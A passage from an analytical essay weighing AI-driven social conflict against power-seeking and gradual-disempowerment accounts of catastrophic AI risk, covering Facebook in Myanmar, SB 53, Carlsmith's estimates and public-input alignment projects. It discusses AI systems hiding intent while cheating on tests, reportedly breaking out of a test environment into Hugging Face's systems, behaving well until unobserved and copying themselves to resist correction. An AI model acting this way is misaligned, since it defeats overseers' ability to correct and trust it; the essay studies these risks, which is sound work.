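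The mission's public statements about Facebook became more cautious. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's report that August used a weaker word, calling the role "significant". It described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective" (Euronews, 2018). Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), a legal commentary, notes that the report placed Facebook's role in the context of decades of discrimination and abuse, in which the army itself had spread hate speech.

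Most of the failures the mission named were in moderation rather than ranking. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) lists users' unfamiliarity with the platform's rules and Facebook's technical trouble with local fonts among them. Within hours of the August report, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, which together with one Instagram account had almost 12 million followers, and admitted that it had been too slow, according to The Jakarta Post (2018). Facebook's failure to remove hateful posts doesn't show that its algorithm promoted them, and only promotion would make this a case of harm by an AI system.

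Amnesty International (2022) concluded that Facebook's ranking system had actively amplified content that incited violence against the Rohingya. It drew on the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed to the US Congress in 2021. In some of these documents, Facebook staff acknowledged that features designed to keep people engaged helped hate speech to flourish. This is good evidence of how the system tended to behave, but much of it concerns Facebook worldwide or the years after 2017, so it can't show how much the algorithms contributed to the killing.

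The mission left that question open. It wanted social media companies to allow an independent, thorough examination of how people had used their platforms to incite violence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*. An assessment that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR in 2018 similarly found that people had used the platform to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood.

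Another possible explanation is that Myanmar's army was determined to drive out the Rohingya and could have done so without a ranking algorithm. Around 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 1978 and around 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed. An article republished by Transcend describes a *New York Times* investigation which found that the army had also used Facebook over several years to spread propaganda and false news. Facebook may have done more to make other people in Myanmar support or tolerate the violence than to cause it.

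Researchers can sometimes estimate such effects. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, a radio station called for the killing of Tutsi. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10 per cent of participation in the violence. The main inquiries into Myanmar made no such comparison. If Facebook's ranking had an effect of similar size, it would have contributed to hundreds of deaths or more, and the army would still have carried out most of the atrocity without it.

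The case gives the direct version some support, since an AI-driven ranking system probably worsened a conflict that killed thousands. But the conflict was old, and the system probably didn't start it. The system also did what its designers had trained it to do, which was to hold people's attention, so the case resembles Critch and Russell's story of the email helper more than a chatbot that insults its users. The harm to the Rohingya was terrible, but Myanmar's government survived, and the violence was far from a catastrophe on a world scale.

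Conflict would have to spread much further to threaten humanity as a whole. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3 per cent of the world's population, and the population soon grew past its earlier level. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. That estimate covers wars from every cause, so disputes over the behaviour of AI systems could account for only part of it, and nobody has estimated how large a part.

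### Whether societies can absorb the shocks

Sceptics can reply to both versions that societies recover from most disruptions. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give this reply some support in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. That would give people time to adapt. They consider lost trust, inequality and damage to democracy extremely serious risks, but unlikely to be existential. They also observe that Kasirzadeh's scenario still depends heavily on hostile people such as cyberattackers. They still want governments to build resilience, for instance by protecting the free press and strengthening the institutions that respond when something goes wrong.

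History gives some reason for optimism. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but European civilisation survived. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the host, Robert Wiblin, says that from his view of the world he would expect far more disasters that kill millions than actually happen, so he must be underestimating whatever prevents them. Ord agrees that this is somewhat reassuring, but adds that the record will be a poor guide if technology gives a hundred times as many people the means to do something terrible.

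Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports her reply. The virus spread worldwide within months, but so did the research that produced vaccines within a year, and no large society collapsed.

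A better answer to the sceptics is that several shocks may arrive together. Suppose a society depends on four systems, say its power supply, banks, hospitals and courts, and can cope with two failures in the same year but not three. Each system has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more coincide is about 0.4 per cent. Now suppose one year in ten is a bad year, in which each system has a 55 per cent chance of failing, and the chance in other years is only 5 per cent. Each system still fails in 10 per cent of years on average, but the chance that three or more fail together rises about tenfold, to 4 per cent.

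These two societies would look the same to someone who checked each system's record separately. AI might make a real society's systems more likely to fail together, which is the more dangerous pattern, because banks, hospitals and government offices increasingly rely on the same few models and one fault or attack could affect them all. Social conflict might do the same, since people who distrust their government may ignore its instructions in every emergency at once.

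Still, coinciding shocks don't always overwhelm a country. In 2020 the United States had a pandemic, a sudden recession, mass protests against police violence and a disputed election. A mob stormed the Capitol in January 2021, but Congress certified the result the same night and power changed hands on schedule. Surviving single shocks doesn't show that a country is safe, because several could coincide. To make a collapse likely, though, the shocks would also have to disable the institutions that organise recovery. Even then, the survivors might rebuild, so the argument from coinciding shocks supports a risk of catastrophe better than it supports Kasirzadeh's stronger claim about irreversible collapse.

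### What the law counts as catastrophic

Laws on advanced AI mostly define catastrophe in ways that leave this route out. The State of California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the state. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

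- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot insulted a religion and 60 people died in the riot that followed, SB 53 would not treat the danger as a catastrophic risk. Enough people would have died, but insulting a religion isn't on the law's list. A chatbot that threatens to expose its user comes closer, because extortion is on the list, but one such threat is very unlikely to kill 50 people. SB 53 would not cover Facebook's 2017 ranking system at all, because the law applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the attack on the power grids might qualify if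 a covered model carried it out unsupervised, but the loss of trust over the preceding years would not.

The wording is narrow for a sensible reason. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a weapon, but not whether millions of conversations will contribute to a civil war ten years later. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

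European law comes closer, because the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" from the most capable general-purpose models. Its introductory text mentions harm to democratic processes, as well as events that set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or community. In practice the focus is narrower, since the voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act requires every signatory to assess four specific risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider other risks, but they have more discretion over whether to include social conflict.

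A ranking system like Facebook's falls more clearly under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommendation algorithms, pose to civic debate, elections and public security. That duty covers only harm within the EU, so Facebook would not have had to assess its algorithms' effects in Myanmar.

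## Comparison with power-seeking and loss-of-control accounts

Most research on catastrophic risk from AI, like the European code, puts loss of control ahead of social conflict. Researchers mainly fear that AI systems will seek power, or that people will hand over so much to AI that they no longer control their own societies. If those fears are justified, trying to prevent conflict over chatbots might distract people from a much greater danger.

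### Why an AI system might seek power

Suppose one AI system has the goal of curing a disease and another has the goal of cornering the copper market. Both would do better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch them off, so both would have reason to seek power even if power isn't one of their final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

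*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, explains mathematically why power is useful for most goals. In a simplified version, a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among n others. If the value it places on each outcome is picked at random, using the same distribution for all of them, each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. Staying on is therefore best for n/(n + 1) of possible goals, which is 75 per cent when n is 3 and 99 per cent when n is 99. But developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being shut down, so the result doesn't show how likely a real system is to seek power.

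*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) develops the idea into an argument with six premises. Carlsmith, a philosopher, then worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and has since moved to Anthropic. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

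Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. His later post *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the answers of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
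| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

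Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls his numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 per cent. Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards theirs, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions.

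The superforecasters thought safe systems would be harder to build than Carlsmith did, but they were far more optimistic about how people would respond. Most of the disagreement is over whether dangerous systems would cause enormous damage and whether people would then fail to stop them. The answers depend partly on how well companies, governments and the public respond to trouble. The instability argument is about what might weaken that response, so it overlaps with the power-seeking account on these questions.

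### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's scenario is a form of active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, rather than the passive kind, which comes from overreliance. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary on Inside Privacy, lists evading oversight and executing long-term plans among the capabilities that could make loss of control possible. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems weren't yet capable enough, though the systems were getting better at working without supervision. Bengio and colleagues also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

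The best-developed account of the passive kind is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They begin with the reasons economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. Two of these are that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and that governments and companies need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials can't ignore them for long.

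Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove a government's dependence on its citizens. A government might come to draw most of its revenue from a few companies whose AI systems do nearly all the work, and use other AI systems to staff its offices and police its streets. Citizens might still vote, but the government would lose little by ignoring the result. The companies could use their wealth to influence the law, which could then favour further automation. People could lose control in this way even if nobody took it from them, each decision to replace a person looked sensible to whoever made it, and every AI system did exactly as instructed.

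One objection is that people would still own the companies, so control would pass to a small group rather than disappear. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that owners face competition too. An owner who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to one who let the AI decide, so owners might keep their titles and income but have little say. It is hard to judge how far this would go, since owners have sometimes accepted lower profits to keep control of a firm.

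### The accounts side by side

| | Instability argument | Takeover by power-seeking AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | People's ability to settle conflicts and act together | People's ability to correct AI systems | Institutions' need for people |
| Capability required | Possibly no more than today's | Better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power | Good and cheap enough to replace most human work |
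| Does the AI need aims of its own? | No | Yes | No |
| Speed | Months to decades | Possibly sudden, after a long period of apparent good behaviour | Years to decades |
| Worst outcome | War or the collapse of a large society | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment, perhaps extinction |
| Reversibility | Survivors could probably rebuild | Very unlikely once complete | Harder as dependence grows |
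| Available evidence | Real conflicts, few of them caused by norm-breaking AI | Laboratory tests and the incidents of 2026, but no takeover | Current automation and historical parallels |
| Main remedy | AI fitted to its setting, and institutions that manage conflict | Alignment, monitoring and limits on dangerous systems | Laws and institutions that preserve human influence |

The most important difference is whether the AI has aims of its own, because an AI that does could work against the people trying to correct it. If a chatbot insults a congregation, its maker can retrain it without resistance. A system that wanted to keep its power might behave well during tests, copy itself elsewhere or persuade an employee to help it. Trial and error therefore works well for the chatbot but could fail for the power-seeking system, which might hide its mistakes until people could no longer correct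 it.

The capability row simplifies how the two risks change as AI improves. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish harms that come from AI systems being too competent from harms that come from their being incompetent. They classify takeover as a danger of competence, while social harms can have either cause. Better models may make fewer blunders, such as misjudging what is appropriate at a funeral, but they might do more damage by flattering millions of partisans more effectively. The risk of social conflict could therefore rise or fall as AI improves, while a takeover only becomes more feasible.

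The difference in reversibility is a reason to give loss of control more weight, even if it is less likely, because a permanent loss would affect everyone who might live afterwards. However, the forum essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) at about 12 per cent, and attributes half of this to routes that don't involve loss of control. These are rough personal estimates, and that half covers every way in which AI might worsen other existential risks, so disputes over inappropriate behaviour might account for very little of it.

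The instability argument seems to have more evidence behind it than the takeover argument, since riots and boycotts happen and no AI takeover ever has, but its advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests. Social conflict and norm-breaking by AI systems have both been observed, but observers have seldom seen such norm-breaking cause social conflict on a large scale, and have never seen it lead to a catastrophe. Jha and colleagues point out that claims about AI's effects on society are also speculative to some extent, so the difference is one of degree. They infer that researchers who give takeover a low priority must find it implausible, since almost nobody wants one. That doesn't quite follow, because a researcher could think a takeover likely and still work on social harms if they saw no promising way to prevent a takeover.

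### Power-seeking among many agents

Leibo and colleagues (2025) accept that some misalignment will always remain because developers can only give a machine a goal or rule that is simpler than what people want. They call this difference the specification gap. They also regard power-seeking as normal wherever many agents with different interests interact. Most societies survive power-seeking by politicians, companies and armies.

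In their view, the danger is that one agent, or a closely connected coalition of people, AI systems or both, might gain so much power that nobody else could check it. They think it may be impossible to remove the wish for power from every agent, and would rather build institutions that can withstand that wish. Under polycentric governance, several bodies would monitor powerful agents and punish those that overstepped.

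Suppose a company's AI agents acquire most of a country's power stations. An investigator trained in alignment might first ask whether the agents intended this or someone told them to do it. Leibo and colleagues would be more concerned that one organisation could now switch off the country's electricity, whoever planned the purchases. They would want a competition authority to have stopped the purchases long before.

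The social conflict account has the advantage of covering people who use obedient AI systems to seize power. Carlsmith deliberately leaves such cases out of his estimate, though a dictator with an incorruptible robot police force could be as hard to remove as a rogue machine. Governments can also act on this account now, because they already have laws on mergers, elections and the separation of powers.

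Human and artificial power-seekers differ in ways that affect how they can be restrained. A dictator needs supporters, grows old and can go to prison. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might make so many copies of itself that people couldn't destroy them all, and that there might be no "return address" to threaten with retaliation. The copies might also coordinate far better than any human conspiracy. Institutions that have restrained ambitious people might therefore need to change a great deal before they could restrain AI.

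### Agents that nobody can sanction

In *A theory of appropriateness*, norms depend on sanctions, so it is fair to ask what would happen if an AI system became too powerful to punish. A threat deters an agent that weighs costs and benefits only if

p × S > G,

where G is what the agent gains by breaking the rule, S is the cost of the sanction to it, and p is the probability that it will suffer the sanction. If G is 10 and S is 100, the threat works as long as p is above 0.1. A system that can cover its tracks lowers p, and one that has backups elsewhere lowers S. If S falls below 10, the threat fails even if detection is certain.

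Leibo and colleagues could answer that people don't usually make this calculation. Most of us refrain from robbing our neighbours out of habit and conviction, and would still refrain if the police went on strike. A model trained on human writing might pick up similar habits and keep them when nobody could enforce them. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper wrote that getting a superintelligent system to follow human norms when nobody can sanction it isn't necessarily very different from getting it to accept a bare minimum of human values, such as not killing people. Getting a system to accept those values is an alignment problem, and the appropriateness theory was supposed to offer an alternative to alignment.

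In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues ask what happens when AI systems can manipulate or ignore the feedback people give them. They propose designing decentralised feedback mechanisms that become "stronger, not weaker" when someone tries to manipulate them. Such mechanisms exist in other fields. For example, when criminals find a way to defraud one bank, other banks can learn from the case and block the method. But the banks have to survive the first fraud, and Leibo and colleagues don't explain how a feedback mechanism could learn from an attack that disabled it.

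Another possible answer is that AI systems could restrain each other, so that no single one escaped punishment. This might prevent one system from ruling the rest but still leave people unprotected. Carlsmith mentions the argument that the fate of chimpanzees is now in human hands because people are more intelligent. Human states have competed throughout history, but their competition never gave chimpanzees a share of power. A balance among AI systems would help people only if some of the systems reliably acted on people's behalf, which again requires alignment.

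The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that norms and institutions could replace alignment for very powerful systems. It is much weaker for systems that people can still switch off, which include nearly all the systems the instability argument is about.

### Whether talk of politeness misses the point

The commenter who complained that talk of polite chatbots missed the point expected AI's combined thinking power to exceed humanity's by 2035. If that forecast were right, people would soon need an AI they could "literally trust with our lives" when it acted entirely on its own, and rules about tone in customer service would seem to be poor preparation for that.

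The co-author rightly replied that the scale of possible harm grows as people give AI systems more authority. An assistant that misreads a hospital's customs might embarrass a nurse. If the hospital let it allocate intensive-care beds, the same misreading could kill patients. The co-author also argued that governance lessons from moderating chatbots' speech will carry over to AI systems that act in the world.

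Some of it probably will. Moderators have learned that rules need local interpretation and that people want a way to appeal. However, moderation mostly relies on someone seeing an offensive message and reporting it so that a company can remove it. A hospital can respond in much the same way if an AI system with control over beds makes an open mistake. If the system has learned to falsify its records, there is no visible message to report. Delegating more authority increases the harm from both failures, but experience with rude chatbots prepares people mainly for open mistakes.

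The commenter later said they mostly agreed with the theory and that only its picture of the future had put them off. The co-author conceded that a speculative sentence about the future in the longer paper didn't really follow from the theory. Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. If people have decades before AI systems can resist correction, they can learn from many small failures and improve their institutions as they go, but few courts or legislatures will have changed anything if that point is only two or three years away.

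### Training by imitation and training by reward

Leibo and colleagues are confident about AI systems' motives partly because of how companies train the systems. In *A theory of appropriateness*, they wrote that the most powerful AI systems of the day had all learned by imitating human language. They contrasted this with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They thought reinforcement learning really had seemed likely to produce agents with alien goals, and that many early fears about alignment depended on it.

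This was an oversimplification even in December 2024. Companies had been using reinforcement learning for years to make chatbots more helpful, with rewards based on people's ratings of their answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason through problems, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. Frontier models still begin by imitating text, but developers now also train them heavily on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming.

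Rewards of this kind can bring back the problem the paper had dismissed. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It may learn to edit the tests if that is easier than fixing the program. This can happen even when the model can correctly describe what the programmer wanted, because training rewarded passing the tests. Penalising the model when its written reasoning mentions cheating doesn't necessarily help. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to cheat.

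So an AI system can know a norm without following it. Leibo and colleagues were right that modern systems understand instructions far better than early writers on AI risk expected, and this still makes many accidents less likely. But their prediction that failures would look like an actor forgetting a part, rather than like indifference to side effects, now seems too optimistic. This objection applies less to the 2025 paper because it assumes that some misalignment will remain whatever developers do.

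A LessWrong commenter suggested a way to combine the two theories. If researchers knew which norms stop ordinary people from doing terrible things in pursuit of their goals, they might be able to identify which kinds of reinforcement learning damage those norms in a model. For example, they could test a model's conduct before and after training it to win at any cost. Alignment researchers could then measure and protect norms during training, and the choice between the two theories would matter less.

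### What happened when agents broke out in 2026

Agents that OpenAI was testing clearly violated a norm when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Breaking into a company's computers is illegal in most countries, and strangers disapprove of it almost everywhere. The break-in was therefore context-inappropriate behaviour by definition, although, like the threatening chatbot's message, it would have been wrong in almost any setting.

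Whether the intrusion was also a loss of control depends on the definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by the severity and duration of the harm. The intrusion was short and reached little customer data, so deviation seems the best label. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a five-level scale, and at the top level corrective measures no longer work. OpenAI could still stop its agents, pause training and repair its test environments, so the incident fell far short of that level. It was an early control failure in a weaker sense, because the agents got past barriers that OpenAI had intended to stop them.

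The agents' behaviour partly resembled power-seeking. They gained access they were not supposed to have, apparently because it would help them in a test. This fits instrumental convergence, since access is useful for many goals. But nothing suggests that they sought lasting influence or tried to prevent OpenAI from permanently shutting them down.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different predictions. If the agents failed mainly because they misjudged which rules applied to them, clearer instructions should prevent most repeat failures. If they failed because training had taught them to reach a goal by any available means, they will tend to break rules that block the goal, even after being told about them. In that case, more capable agents would get past more barriers, and closer monitoring might lead some of them to hide what they were doing.

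Researchers could test whether agents break rules because they misread their setting or because they put the goal above the rules. They would give agents a task that can be finished faster by breaking a rule, and add other rules that people care about just as much but that don't obstruct the task. The instructions would state the rules plainly in half of the trials and omit them in the other half. Agents that misread their setting should break both kinds of rule about equally often, and far less often when the instructions state them. Agents that put the goal first should keep breaking the obstructive rules and mostly respect the others.

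The known facts about the incidents fit the second pattern slightly better, since the agents at Hugging Face seem to have broken a rule that stood in the way of their goal. In September another model got past tighter security, but that episode doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed a plain prohibition, because tighter security is not the same as clearer instructions.

The appropriate remedy also depends on how the break-in is described. If it was mainly a norm violation, a court can treat OpenAI much like an employer whose staff broke the law, and an order to supervise the agents better might be enough. If it was an early control failure, supervision may stop working as the agents improve, and governments would have reason to restrict training before anyone is seriously harmed. The California lawsuit over the break-in asks only for the milder kind of remedy.

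### How each route can feed the other

Social conflict could make loss of control more likely by weakening the people who would have to prevent it. Carlsmith observes that safe methods may cost more or produce less capable systems, so without strong coordination, cautious companies fall behind reckless ones. If distrust between companies or states blocks an agreement, each has more reason to skip expensive precautions. A government exhausted by unrest might also hand policing, censorship or emergency planning to AI systems because it no longer trusted its own officials, which would bring gradual disempowerment closer.

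Conflict could prompt an AI system that had been behaving well to seek power. Carlsmith describes systems that wait to seek power until the risk of being caught is low enough. He suggests that they might stop waiting if other misaligned systems had disrupted civilisation badly enough, and the same reasoning applies to disruption that people cause. For example, if a civil war closed the laboratories that monitor such a system, the system would have less reason to keep cooperating.

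Power-seeking and loss of control can also cause social conflict. Carlsmith includes sowing "confusion, conflict, mistrust" among the methods that a power-seeking system might use to weaken human institutions. Such a system could write inflammatory messages for both sides of a religious dispute, each suited to its readers. Readers would notice no breach of their own group's norms, so developers who looked only for inappropriate replies might miss what the system was doing. Gradual disempowerment could cause conflict without any system planning it. For example, workers who had lost their bargaining power might riot while they still had some chance of being heard.

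Carlsmith's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the links could matter. He puts the probability that large failures grow into the disempowerment of humanity at 40 per cent. If conflict raised that to 50 per cent by making people worse at containing dangerous systems, the total risk would rise from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. That increase of 1.3 percentage points is larger than the superforecasters' estimate of the entire risk.

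Visible failures might also make people more careful. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans. But he doesn't assume that every backlash helps, and mentions that nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in nuclear power that were plausibly harmful on balance. If alarm reduced the chance of trillion-dollar failures from 65 to 50 per cent and conflict had no other effect, the total would fall to 4.0 per cent. If both changes happened together, it would be 4.9 per cent, almost the same as the original estimate. The changes are invented, but they show that someone could accept Carlsmith's whole argument and still not know whether social conflict over AI would make a takeover more or less likely.

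## Measures against social conflict and their effect on loss-of-control risk

Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles to keep disagreement over AI from turning into violent conflict: contextual grounding, community customisation, continual adaptation and polycentric governance. These would give communities more influence over how AI systems behave. Safeguards against loss of control tend to limit that influence, because they hold every copy of a system to the same tested limits. A measure that reduces conflict could therefore make the system harder to control.

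### One tutor in two schools

Suppose a religious school and a secular school use the same AI tutor. Parents at the religious school think questions about sex belong at home, while parents at the secular school want their children to get frank answers. If a 13-year-old at each school asks how contraception works and the tutor gives both the same answer, it will break one school's norms.

Contextual grounding would give the tutor information about its setting, such as the pupil's age, the subject of the lesson and whether the whole class can see the screen. The developer would decide what to collect, within the limits of privacy law. Some norm breaches happen only when a system lacks such information, so this principle is aimed at premise 1 of the instability argument, that AI systems often break norms.

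Community customisation would let each school choose its own rule. In their longer paper, Leibo and colleagues describe a tree of models in which one company trains a general base model, an education firm adapts a copy for tutoring, and each school adapts that copy further. The school could write rules into the system prompt, train the model on examples of good answers, or add tools such as a calculator. The religious school's tutor would then send the pupil to a parent, while the secular school's tutor would explain. This should weaken premise 2, that breaches cause social conflict, as well as premise 1, since neither school has to follow the other's rule.

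With continual adaptation, the tutor would keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release. Leibo and colleagues think a "sanction now" button would be too crude, and would prefer software that recognises disapproval in what people write or how abruptly they end a conversation. Teachers, parents and pupils would in effect decide together how the tutor behaves, though those who complained most would have the most influence. A tutor that visibly responds to complaints might also regain lost trust, which would weaken premise 3.

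Polycentric governance would divide the remaining decisions. The school might control the tutor's tone, the education firm hear appeals, the base model's provider forbid dangerous conduct, and a regulator enforce child-protection law. A parent who disliked an answer could then get it changed locally instead of campaigning for a national ban. This principle therefore mainly addresses premise 4, that backlash produces counterproductive regulation.

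This matching of principles to premises is a reconstruction, since Leibo and colleagues don't pair them this way. None of their four principles does much about distrust between rival states, which may be the main obstacle to coordinated governance.

### Public input into a model's rules

Nobody has tested the whole proposal, but several projects have tried related methods. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model learns to follow. Their 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes produced 75 clauses, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses the constitution to test other models.

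The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. But it was still one model with one set of rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The religious parents would be outvoted if they were a minority.

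OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked possible answers from a chatbot and rated features of an answer on a scale from −10 (the chatbot should avoid the feature) to 10. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

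Agreement on abstract principles may be shallow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse such principles without having a considered view, and that the wording can affect their answers. For instance, they might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Parents who disagree about sex education would all endorse "protect children", but some would do so by withholding information about sex and others by providing it.

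### Group statements and AI representatives

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to find common ground through discussion instead of a vote. Their system, the Habermas Machine, collects each person's opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

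The project involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided on the issue afterwards, and that revised statements took account of minority views.

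A newer method would let people take part in far more discussions by sending AI agents to speak for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics. Each person went through three processes in random order: they joined a discussion with AI agents, an agent that had interviewed them represented them in such a discussion, and they gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone.

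| Process | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Joining the discussion | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 |
| Giving views to a single AI system | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion, based on a separate questionnaire. On the scale in the table, agents closed a little over half of it. People gave similar fairness ratings to the agents' discussion and the one they joined themselves, although one participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

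An earlier stage of the project, which used simulated people, suggests why that might happen. In 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence on the budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. If such agents represented parents in setting the tutor's rules, the most stubborn parents would have an advantage, and others would soon learn to be stubborn too.

### Whether anyone measured conflict or trust

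The Habermas Machine study comes closest to testing the instability argument, because it measured how divided people were as well as whether they liked an answer. But people can move closer on the voting age and still dislike or distrust each other. Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction, perceived fairness and changes of opinion, but each participant's discussion was with AI agents, so nobody had to face a human opponent or accept a real defeat. The constitution project tested the model's answers, and OpenAI's survey recorded people's views of such answers.

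None of these projects tested whether hostile groups became less likely to fight, or whether people trusted an institution more after a decision went against them. A better test would give some pairs of schools an AI tutor with shared rules and let each school in the other pairs customise its own. After a year, researchers could compare complaints, trust in the education authority and each school's attitude to the other. If they measured only satisfaction, customisation could look successful because it reduced complaints, even if it also increased contempt for the other school.

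### What preferences leave out

Some critics think collecting more preferences can't solve the problem, however well researchers do it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that the categories are often fixed before anyone is asked to choose. The paper calls this "ontological flattening", where a system turns a contested idea into a narrow label and treats it as neutral, and the people affected can't challenge it.

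One of his examples is a two-year project with 30 community organisations to make AI-generated pictures of public spaces more inclusive. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the training method used majority votes to choose a winner. The trained model's pictures beat the original model's more often than they lost, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that both pictures were equally good, or that a picture can't show whether a square feels safe to a woman walking home at night, and the training data didn't distinguish between the two.

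Mushkani accepts simplification when designers limit its use, record dissent and let the people affected revise the categories. For the tutor, this would mean asking parents what counts as a respectful answer before asking them to rate answers for respect. His cases come from urban design and illustrate the problem, but they don't show how common it is.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, find that a chatbot can reflect society's disagreements on average while hiding them from every individual user. If 60 per cent of users favour a policy and the chatbot agrees with each user, 60 per cent of its answers will favour the policy. The chatbot would get a perfect score on a test of overall balance, even though it had shown no user an opposing argument.

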